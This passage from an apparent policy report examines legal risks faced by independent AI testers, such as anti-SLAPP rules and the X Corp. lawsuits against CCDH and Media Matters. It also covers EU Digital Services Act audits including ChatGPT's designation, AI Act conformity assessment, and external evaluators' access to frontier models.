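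The directive covers only civil cases with cross-border implications, but it defines these broadly. A German developer suing a German tester in Germany over a purely German matter would fall outside it, while a case involving an American developer would normally qualify. The early-dismissal rule stops only manifestly unfounded claims, so a company that had found a real error in the test could probably keep its case going.

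EU countries had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. Malta did so first, in 2024, but many other governments were still drafting their laws in the year before the deadline. If a government is late, a tester generally can't invoke the directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. A tester sued in Europe therefore first needs to know which country's courts have the case and what that country has passed. The directive doesn't apply in English courts, and the anti-SLAPP rules Parliament passed in 2023 cover only cases about economic crime.

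### Suing over the terms of use

A company that would struggle to prove a finding false can instead sue for breach of contract, even if the finding is correct. Anyone who opens an account with an AI product agrees to the company's terms, which often ban automated collection of answers or attempts to get around safeguards. Both are ordinary parts of testing.

In July 2023, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that has also tested ChatGPT by posing as a teenager, over a report from that February. The report estimated that ten accounts reinstated by Elon Musk's Twitter would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. CCDH had collected the accounts' posts with a scraping tool, which copies data from a website automatically. It had opened a Twitter account in 2019 and accepted terms that banned scraping. X Corp. said that advertisers had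 left and that it had lost "at least tens of millions of dollars", though it did not sue for defamation.

In March 2024 a federal judge in California threw out *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc.* (CCDH), in a ruling reproduced by FindLaw. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. He applied California's anti-SLAPP law because collecting the data was part of preparing the reports, and because all the losses X Corp. claimed came from what CCDH had published. X Corp.'s lawyers had conceded that it claimed no losses from the scraping alone.

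One of the two main reasons the contract claim failed was that the losses were not foreseeable. Under California law, a company can recover only losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. In 2019, CCDH could not have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter and bring back banned accounts. X Corp. replied that its terms had always warned that policies might change, but the judge thought this argument would make any loss foreseeable.

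The second reason was that the Constitution doesn't let a company avoid the strict rules of defamation by seeking damages for harm to its reputation through a different legal claim. The judge contrasted the case with one brought by Planned Parenthood after activists secretly filmed its staff. Planned Parenthood could recover the cost of extra security, which it would probably have needed even if the activists had published nothing.

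X Corp. has appealed, arguing that the judge wrongly turned "vanilla breach of contract" and related claims into a defamation case, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* records that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and has not yet decided it. The judges seemed sceptical of X Corp.'s case at the hearing, Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned its claim for damages, and another doubted that a nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information.

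A win for CCDH would not fully protect AI testers. The judge never decided whether the scraping had broken the contract, or whether a ban on scraping for research is valid. The Knight Institute and other civil liberties groups asked the court to refuse to enforce such a ban when a company uses it to get around defamation law. A tester who opens an account to publish an error rate could foresee the company's losses better than CCDH could in 2019. The constitutional argument would still help that tester, but the company might recover direct costs, such as those of tracking down fake accounts, and it could close the tester's account.

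X Corp.'s case against Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, has gone very differently. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that advertisements for big brands had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X Corp. alleges that the group set up its account to produce pairings that ordinary users would almost never see. Suzuki made much the same complaint about the modified course, and a developer might make it about a cleverly worded prompt. The Texas judge has allowed claims of business disparagement and interference with X Corp.'s contracts and prospective business, according to The Blaze's *Texas judge sets stage for Elon Musk to drag leftist Media Matters*. In April 2026 he ordered the group to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process, Brewer (2026) reported in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*.

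The choice of court probably helped X Corp. It sued Media Matters in the Northern District of Texas, where neither side is based, and later changed its terms to require all disputes to go there, according to Michigan Public (2025). State anti-SLAPP law doesn't protect defendants in federal courts in Texas, though it protected CCDH in California. X Corp. has also sued in Ireland and Singapore. In December 2025 an American appeals court lifted an order blocking the foreign suits, because Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them. By then the group said it had spent millions of dollars on the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Testers have reason to read the clause on courts before they accept a product's terms, since it may matter more than the ban on scraping.

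### Pressure from governments

Officials can also put pressure on testers without proving any finding false. In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from Media Matters, and in August a federal judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. That December the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five people it accused of pushing American platforms to censor speech. One of them, CCDH head Imran Ahmed, lives in the United States, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that it had used an investigation and a condition on an advertising merger to drive away NewsGuard's customers. A tester that fears losing its customers or its director's visa may avoid testing companies with allies in government. Supporters of these measures say that such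 groups organise boycotts of lawful speech, but a government that objects to a rating can publish its criticisms of the method.

### A legal safe harbour for testers

Many researchers want a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who test AI products in good faith. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing testers for breaking a ban on scraping or on probing safeguards, provided the testers followed certain rules. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from suspending testers' accounts for the same reasons. Speakers at the 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI widely supported more protection of both kinds.

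Software security already has something similar. Many companies invite researchers to look for flaws and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But at the workshop Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that protections written for security testing may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for bias or harmful advice. If so, a person who breaks into a chatbot's database to find a flaw might have clearer protection than one who tests its answers to medical questions. Geiger wanted laws to mention risks such as bias and harmful advice explicitly.

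There is still little evidence that lawsuits are deterring AI testers. Geiger said that real examples of abandoned research would help the case for new laws. These are hard to find, because a group that drops a test on its lawyer's advice has little reason to announce it. The Consumers Union and Media Matters cases at least show that the costs can be large enough to frighten a small organisation.

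Companies can reasonably object to a blanket right to keep an account open. Someone who asks a chatbot a hundred times how to make a nerve agent may be a researcher or may want a nerve agent, and the right would protect both because the company can't tell which from the questions. Testers of dangerous subjects could register beforehand with a university or another trusted body, and the company could suspend unregistered accounts while an outside reviewer hears appeals. Someone who checks voting deadlines or medicine doses shouldn't need to register, since the questions are harmless and a company that knew who was asking might give that account special treatment.

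A safe harbour written by the company offers the least protection. The company can withdraw it or decide that a critical tester was not acting in good faith. It could also demand a veto over publication. A law that let a court decide what counts as good faith would be better. The conditions could be fairly simple: testers would use only their own accounts, avoid collecting other people's private data and promptly tell the company about any flaw that could cause serious harm.

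A sensible safe harbour would mainly stop a company from using its terms of use to punish a finding that it can't show to be wrong. It would not cover a finding that the tester knew to be false, or stop a company from suing for defamation over an honest one. Testers would still need anti-SLAPP laws to end weak cases before the legal bills ruin them.

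## What does the EU's Digital Services Act require of auditors?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires the companies behind the largest services to hire an auditor every year, whereas a safe harbour would protect people who choose to test an AI product. The requirement will soon apply to OpenAI, because the European Commission has put ChatGPT under the act's strictest rules. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

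### Why a platform law covers ChatGPT

The act places its heaviest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission decides which services qualify and has designated 28.

The act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject and that returns results in any format, so a paragraph written by a language model counts. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued that ChatGPT meets this definition whenever it searches the web, which it does for 46% of queries by an estimate they cite. They thought it also meets the definition when it answers from its training alone, because the user wants the same information either way. That stretches the definition, since the model isn't searching any websites in that case.

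On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it answers users' prompts, "including by searching the web". Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission publishes such figures but does not endorse how companies calculate them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

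OpenAI's new duties start four months after the Commission notified it of the decision. The Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027", and PPC Land gives it as the end of December. The four months end on 31 December 2026 if the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement. OpenAI could challenge the designation in court, but Amazon and Zalando have both lost such challenges in the EU's General Court and are appealing, according to Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*.

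It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, wrote that it reaches the part "that retrieves, not the part that talks". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to Snapchat's designation, which the Commission based on the app's social network and not its private messaging. They also see a case that OpenAI must assess the chat function anyway, because the act requires companies to examine risks from a service's "related systems". The Commission has claimed the power to investigate related systems "where applicable", but has not said whether chat is one.

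The act covers ChatGPT's search function, but it is unclear whether it covers chat without search. This could matter to a voter in Lyon who asks ChatGPT for a registration deadline. If ChatGPT searches the web, its answer clearly falls under the act. If it answers without searching, OpenAI could argue that the act doesn't apply, even though the answer is more likely to be out of date and the voter may not notice the difference. An auditor should therefore at least test what triggers a search.

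The act also covers a chatbot that is part of a service the Commission has already designated. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as Grok is. X is already designated as a very large online platform, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026.

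### The auditor's duties and powers

Article 37 of the act requires the company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met all its due-diligence duties under the act and any commitments it has made under the EU's codes of conduct. The most important duty is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, public health or elections. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must do the work.

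The company chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, but Article 37 sets some limits. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. The regulation's examples of such services include software consulting, staff training and one-off tests of a content-moderation system. The firm that audits the company's accounts may still do the DSA audit.

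No auditor may do a company's DSA audits for more than ten years in a row. This limit is generous because a decade of fees gives an auditor a strong reason to stay on good terms with the client. But a shorter limit might achieve little by itself, since auditors in Gujarat still misreported under old pollution rules that allowed them only three years.

The rules on access are much stronger. The company must give the auditor all the data needed for the audit, including personal data, and access to premises, computer systems and testing environments. Employees and subcontractors must be available for questions. The company may not influence the auditor's methods or choice of samples. METR's access to Anthropic depends on a promise, whereas a company that shut out its DSA auditor would be breaking the law. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches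 of the act.

The Commission had language models in mind when it adopted these rules in 2023. The regulation mentions "chat functionalities" among the things an auditor could examine, and it suggests testing algorithms by scraping data from the live service or trying to make the system fail. However, auditors must run tests only if they have "reasonable doubts" that the company complies with a duty, or if they consider tests necessary.

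### Three possible opinions

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the company's benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which must be negative if any conclusion is negative. A company that breaks one rule about its advertising archive therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that breaks 20 rules, including some that protect children. Readers will learn much more from the separate conclusions.

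An auditor who can't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion must explain why in the report. Auditors have often given such explanations, which resemble an accountant's disclaimer of opinion, although the Act has no specific term for them.

Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the audit report to describe the auditor's methods, declare its interests and list the third parties it consulted. If the audit opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

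### From the auditor to the public

The auditor gives the report to the company, which sends it to the Commission and to the regulator in the EU country where the company is based. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The dates below are based on the assumption that the Commission notified OpenAI on 31 August.

| Step | Deadline in the rules | Latest date for ChatGPT's first audit |
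|---|---|---|
| The audited period starts | Four months after notification | End of December 2026 |
| The auditor completes the report | Within a year of that start | End of December 2027 |
| OpenAI sends it to the regulators | Without undue delay | Soon after completion |
| OpenAI responds to any recommendations | Within one month of receiving them | End of January 2028 |
| OpenAI publishes the report and its response | Within three months of receiving the report | End of March 2028 |

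By March 2028 OpenAI will probably have replaced the models the auditor examined. The audit will be more useful for judging how the company manages risk than for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

The company responds with an audit implementation report, in which it can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead.

Before publication, the company may remove confidential information and anything that could expose serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. But it must send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. Google (2024) released the first public audit of YouTube, labelled "Non-Confidential Version". Readers of such a version face the same gaps as readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Under the Act, however, officials can read what the company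 removed and object to it, whereas Anthropic was free to refuse Liam Byrne's committee.

### What the audits have found

Most of the large platforms hired Big Four accounting firms for their first audits, which were published at the end of 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists the auditors of eight social media services. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which reported a substantial number of failings, and switched to BDO for the 2025 round. The rules would have allowed X to look for a milder auditor, though the switch isn't evidence that it did.

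Negative opinions are normal. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) found that every service audited in 2024 except Wikipedia, 18 of 19, had at least one negative conclusion. Of the 21 services whose reports came out on time in 2025, 19 received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

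The conclusions on individual duties look much better. According to KPMG (2026), the negative share fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. Gjorgjiev and colleagues, who work for KPMG, regard this as a measurable improvement in compliance. It may be, but the companies could also have hired more lenient auditors or learned to document their work better. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

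The percentages for positive, qualified and negative conclusions add up to 100 in each year, so they apparently leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. In KPMG's chart of the 2025 results, such duties made up about a fifth of the total for one service. The omission matters because the Commission is often investigating these same duties.

### Do the audits match the Commission's own findings?

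Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the auditor FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row in the 2026 round. Pornhub had again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites, but FTI rejected the argument. The Commission had already reached a similar preliminary view in March (SCL, *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*).

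Pornhub's auditor was willing to give the client that paid it the same unwelcome finding twice. But the second rating shows how little an audit can do alone, because Pornhub had not changed its policy after the first.

The Commission raised serious concerns about Stripchat and Snapchat within months of the two companies receiving the most favourable audit opinions of 2025. Stripchat was among the four pornography sites in that preliminary finding, which criticised sites for letting visitors simply declare that they were adults. Shelton (2026) reported in *Online porn sites putting kids' safety at risk, EU says* that the Commission accused Snapchat of endangering children on the same day.

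The auditors have some defence, because the Commission's findings are preliminary and the companies can still answer them. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors also came out only in July 2025, and Gjorgjiev and colleagues expected them to shape the following year's audits. An auditor could reasonably have applied a looser standard before then. Even so, a parent who took Stripchat's clean audit as evidence that the site kept children out would have been misled.

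In the first round of audits, KPMG gave no conclusion on whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks, and EY gave none for Facebook. For these platforms, there was therefore no audit conclusion on systemic risks to compare with the European Commission's findings. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that in February it had preliminarily found TikTok's design addictive, citing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. It issued similar findings against Facebook and Instagram in July.

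A negative audit rarely leads to a fine. By the end of August 2026, the Commission had fined only X, Temu and AliExpress, for a total of €870 million. It fined Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products on its marketplace. Temu's audit report was not published with the others in 2025.

### Skipping what the regulator is investigating

Holznagel first criticizes those missing conclusions. EY argued that it couldn't be sure enough to give an opinion because the Commission's investigation of Facebook might turn up significant evidence against the company. EY also said that Facebook had cooperated fully.

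EY had a point about positive conclusions, since an auditor who says with reasonable assurance that a company complied looks foolish if the regulator already holds evidence that it didn't. But this doesn't explain why EY couldn't report the faults it had found itself. Holznagel points out that FTI audited how X assesses its risks while the Commission was investigating the same subject, and reported that it had seen no evidence of "robust and effective" assessments. The regulation treats outside warning signs, which surely include an open investigation, as a reason to test more.

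The problem continued into the second round, when Commission investigations still constrained the overall conclusions, according to KPMG.

### Marking companies by their own standards

The auditors also lacked settled criteria. The act requires a company to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, but doesn't define "frequently". Holznagel expected auditors to explain what such words require, but EY mostly copied the text of the law into its report as the criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where these existed. Facebook's definition of "frequently" started at seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user within the region for 24 hours. Holznagel thought this surprisingly lenient, but found no case in which EY had called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

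This seems to conflict with Brown's account of the same audits, in which each firm built its own tests from the text of the law. Both accounts can be true, because the firms decided how to check the companies, while the companies often decided what would count as passing.

EY's contract with Meta states that EY will not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's assurance report states that Meta is responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The Commission's regulation partly supports EY by requiring auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses. Holznagel argues that this can only mean using compatible measurements, since the act requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with the company's reading of it. He has the better argument about the purpose of the audit, but the Commission's rule makes EY's approach easy to defend.

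The regulation offers a partial remedy. If a company meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks is too low, the auditor can criticise the benchmark in a "positive with comments" conclusion. The company still passes, but the disagreement becomes public. Publishing the benchmarks also helps, because otherwise nobody outside Facebook would have known about the seven violations.

The Commission's guidelines give every auditor the same reference point. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies in the 2026 round compared their child-protection measures with the July 2025 guidelines, although these aren't binding. Slaughter and May expects AI providers to have little guidance for assessing their risks. For example, neither the act nor the regulation specifies how often a chatbot may give voters a wrong deadline before its maker has failed to protect elections. OpenAI will probably propose a limit,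 and its auditor will have to decide whether to accept it.

### Checking the paperwork or the harm

Holznagel's other main complaint is that auditors checked whether companies had followed a process for assessing risk, but seldom whether the companies' conclusions were right. At YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons behind each risk score. Its report doesn't make clear whether it questioned those criteria or made its own estimate of the risks. EY also disclaimed any assurance on the design and operation of YouTube's algorithms, saying that algorithms may not work consistently and can carry their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements.

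EY said it had examined the algorithms only as far as it needed to for the act's specific requirements. Those requirements are broad, which makes the limitation hard to justify. The regulation requires auditors to assess whether a company's measures against risk are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing the risk before and after the company introduced them. An auditor can hardly do that for a video-recommendation system without forming a view of how it works. Holznagel concedes that most of the detailed rules are about how the company made its assessment, which encourages a procedural audit.

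In its regulation, the Commission calls the audits one of several sources that regulators can use. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, regulators may take the results into account. The Commission never presented the audits as proof of safety, and Scott and Jahangir warn that the audit documents don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

A disclaimer like EY's would weaken an audit of ChatGPT much more than an audit of YouTube. An auditor who declines to judge YouTube's algorithms can still check its complaint forms, advertising archive and terms of service. ChatGPT's answers all come from a model, so an auditor who gave no assurance on the model would leave out most of what users care about. A far better audit would ask ChatGPT a large sample of questions and publish the error rate, using the methods described earlier for uncommissioned tests. The auditor could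 also use its inside access to find out why the errors happened.

### A second check by researchers

The act lets independent researchers examine the same risks. Under Article 40(4), they can request unpublished data from the company if they need it to study systemic risks or the company's measures against them. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it doesn't choose or pay the researchers.

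Outside testers of chatbots have to invent their questions or collect them elsewhere, so they don't know how closely the error rate they measure matches what users experience. A vetted researcher could solve this problem by asking OpenAI for a sample of the election questions that Europeans have put to ChatGPT search, with the answers and the sources it cited. OpenAI would have good grounds to insist on removing personal details first, since people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves.

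Auditors can then use the published research as evidence. If researchers found that ChatGPT often gave wrong deadlines in smaller languages, the next auditor would find it harder to accept a reassuring risk assessment without testing it.

Few people have used vetted access so far, and the Commission adopted the detailed rules for it only in July 2025. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of that year, and applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. That work should give an early idea of what researchers could learn about ChatGPT.

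Under Article 40(12), researchers who meet some of the same conditions, including those at nonprofits, can get a service's publicly accessible data without being vetted. A European group sued for scraping would therefore have a better defense than the Center for Countering Digital Hate had when X Corp. sued it. The Commission fined X in 2025 partly for obstructing this kind of access. But most ChatGPT conversations, unlike most of X, are private, so researchers who want to know what ChatGPT tells its users will usually need the vetted route or will have to put questions to ChatGPT themselves.

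## What outside checks does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety of AI products, lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, and in seven of them companies assess their own products. People often believe, wrongly, that an independent auditor must approve every high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, before a company can sell it. Outsiders have a bigger role in checking AI in medical devices, and a less certain one in checking the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT also faces yearly audits under the Digital Services Act.

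### When a company assesses itself

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a company must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the law's requirements on training data, risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The European Commission's *Article 43*, part of an online guide to the Act, sets out which procedure applies. In areas such as hiring, education and policing, companies use "internal control", which involves no outside body.

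BABL AI audited Eightfold's AI Interviewer for New York, but if Eightfold sold the tool in the EU once the rules apply, its own staff would do the whole assessment. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, lists the steps. The staff would verify that the company's quality management system meets the Act, examine the technical documentation to see whether the tool complies, and verify that the way they designed and built the tool matches the documentation. Eightfold would then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking, which products also carry after an outside assessment.

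The EU AI Act covers far more than New York's law but doesn't require an outside check, which New York requires for one narrow calculation. Job applicants would be better off with a law that required outside checks on everything the EU law covers.

One argument for self-assessment is that few organisations know how to assess these systems, and a rushed approval from an inexperienced auditor could reassure people without protecting them. Another is that authorities can inspect a product after it goes on sale and fine a company that broke the rules. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider whether enough assessors exist and how well internal control works, which is hard to judge until companies have used the procedure for a while.

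### When a notified body must check

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. EU medical device law already requires an outside assessment by a notified body for software that looks for signs of cancer in medical scans, and the AI Act adds its own requirements to that assessment.

The notified body can examine the data the company used to train and test the software. If the company's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it can run its own. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model. This review is much deeper than BABL AI's audit of AI Interviewer.

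Makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess their own systems if they have followed harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. If those standards don't exist yet, or a company has followed only part of them, it generally needs an assessment by a notified body. For systems intended for the police or immigration authorities, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place.

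To become a notified body under Article 31 of the Act, an organisation must be independent of the company whose product it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that product, and of the company's competitors. The shareholding ban that Brundage and colleagues proposed doesn't cover competitors. The body and its assessors also can't help to design or market such products, or do consulting work that would conflict with their judgement.

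The body needs enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data, and enough expertise of its own to judge any work it gives to subcontractors. Its staff must keep what they learn confidential, but they may share it with the authorities that oversee the body.

The main weakness is that the company normally chooses and pays the notified body, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The Act makes it harder to shop around for a lenient body by requiring applicants to declare that they haven't made the same application to another one, and by requiring notified bodies to tell each other about refusals. Neither rule stops a company from choosing a body with a reputation for leniency.

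### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules before most of them had taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the eight listed areas | Recruitment tool | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
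| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union cited late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments as reasons for the delay. EU countries have therefore probably designated few notified bodies under the AI Act so far. Article 35 requires the Commission to publish a list of these bodies and what each may assess, so a buyer can check whether a particular body is listed.

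Notified bodies that already approve medical devices and similar products may also assess the AI requirements if a regulator has checked their independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. According to the amendment's preamble, their power to assess the AI requirements lasts 18 months, so it would expire six months before the AI rules for those products begin. A device maker would be wise to ask early whether its notified body has applied.

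An exemption for older systems may matter more to buyers than the new dates. If a company sells one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without any assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An employer could buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that nobody, including its maker, has assessed under the Act. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

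The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of this system, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law. For some other products, safety law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option if it also follows standards that cover all the AI requirements, so AI in a regulated product may reach buyers without an outside check.

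One change reduces the company's control over its assessor. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns it to a notified body and the company pays. Gujarat made a similar compromise in 2015, when it reformed its whole audit system after the experiment with a central fund. Plants still paid for their audits but could no longer choose the auditor. The new rule will apply to few products, though, because few of these systems need an outside assessment.

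### Outside evaluators of the most powerful models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds a commitment to bring in independent external evaluators.

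Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitment to external evaluation. Meta refused to sign.

Under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the risk they are studying, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The AI Office wants to score evaluators on such criteria. In July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free of the company's managerial, financial and operational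 influence. Accenture would struggle to score well under a strict version of this criterion, since Anthropic is both its client and its supplier. METR's score would depend on whether its reliance on Anthropic for access counts as operational influence.

The Code excuses a company from external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the company can show that its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. This is sensible for small updates, but it relies on the company's own comparison. The second is when the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company could abuse this exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, so the AI Office should ask to see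 the terms it offered as well as evidence that the search failed.

### What counts as "appropriate" access

The Code requires companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels (ALs) that they think match three standards in the Code. The ALs describe what evaluators can see and do, and are separate from the AI Assurance Levels discussed earlier.

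| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including versions without safety training, and read its raw reasoning | Hidden instructions, broad training topics, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on new data and see the probability of each word it produces | Also how the company ran its own tests, and the model's settings and tools | "State of the art" |
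| AL3 | Also inspect and change the computations inside it | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | "More innovative" |

Deeper access matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), and would need roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. An evaluator at AL2 can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its words. The calculation covers only that exact wording, so the evaluator would still have to look for other ways of giving the same advice.

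Companies worry that evaluators with this much access could leak secrets or work out how the model is built. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly control these risks, for instance by letting evaluators work through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. They argue that AL2 is already feasible.

The standards' names can be misleading, because "best practice" is the lowest of the three. The researchers also based the levels largely on what companies were publicly known to have done by January 2026. If companies became less generous, a definition based on their practice could become less demanding. The levels also hardly differ in the time they give evaluators. The first two both allow at least 20 business days, although the paper describes AL2 as giving evaluators longer.

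The Code also treats twenty business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have often given evaluators less. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic may have had a reason for treating that model differently, but a week leaves little time to design a new test or repeat one that failed.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers deeper access, including several versions of their safeguards and details of known weaknesses. OpenAI also told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, which was useful, but METR could not verify this without seeing the results. By January 2026, no outside evaluator seemed to have had AL3 access to a leading company's closed model.

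METR's later work inside Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels, because METR saw a lot of internal data but did not test the unreleased models itself. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't simply replace another, since a hidden fault may be nearly impossible to find from documents alone. A report on an external evaluation should therefore list the model access, information and time the evaluators had separately, as well as any overall level.

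### The Commission's own evaluations

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose AI model without an invitation from the company. *Article 92* of the Act allows the AI Office to do so to check whether the company complies with the Act, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

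*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows more access than METR has had. The European Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and everything that the company's employees can use. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This would keep the company from learning the test questions, which is a risk when evaluators work on the company's equipment.

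When choosing experts, the European Commission must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources they share with an AI company. It must also consider their contracts with any AI company over at least the previous 12 months and their earlier evaluations for the Commission. None of these automatically excludes an expert. This flexibility is necessary because a ban on recent contracts could rule out many of the people who have tested the most advanced models. The company being evaluated can object to an expert but can't choose the replacement.

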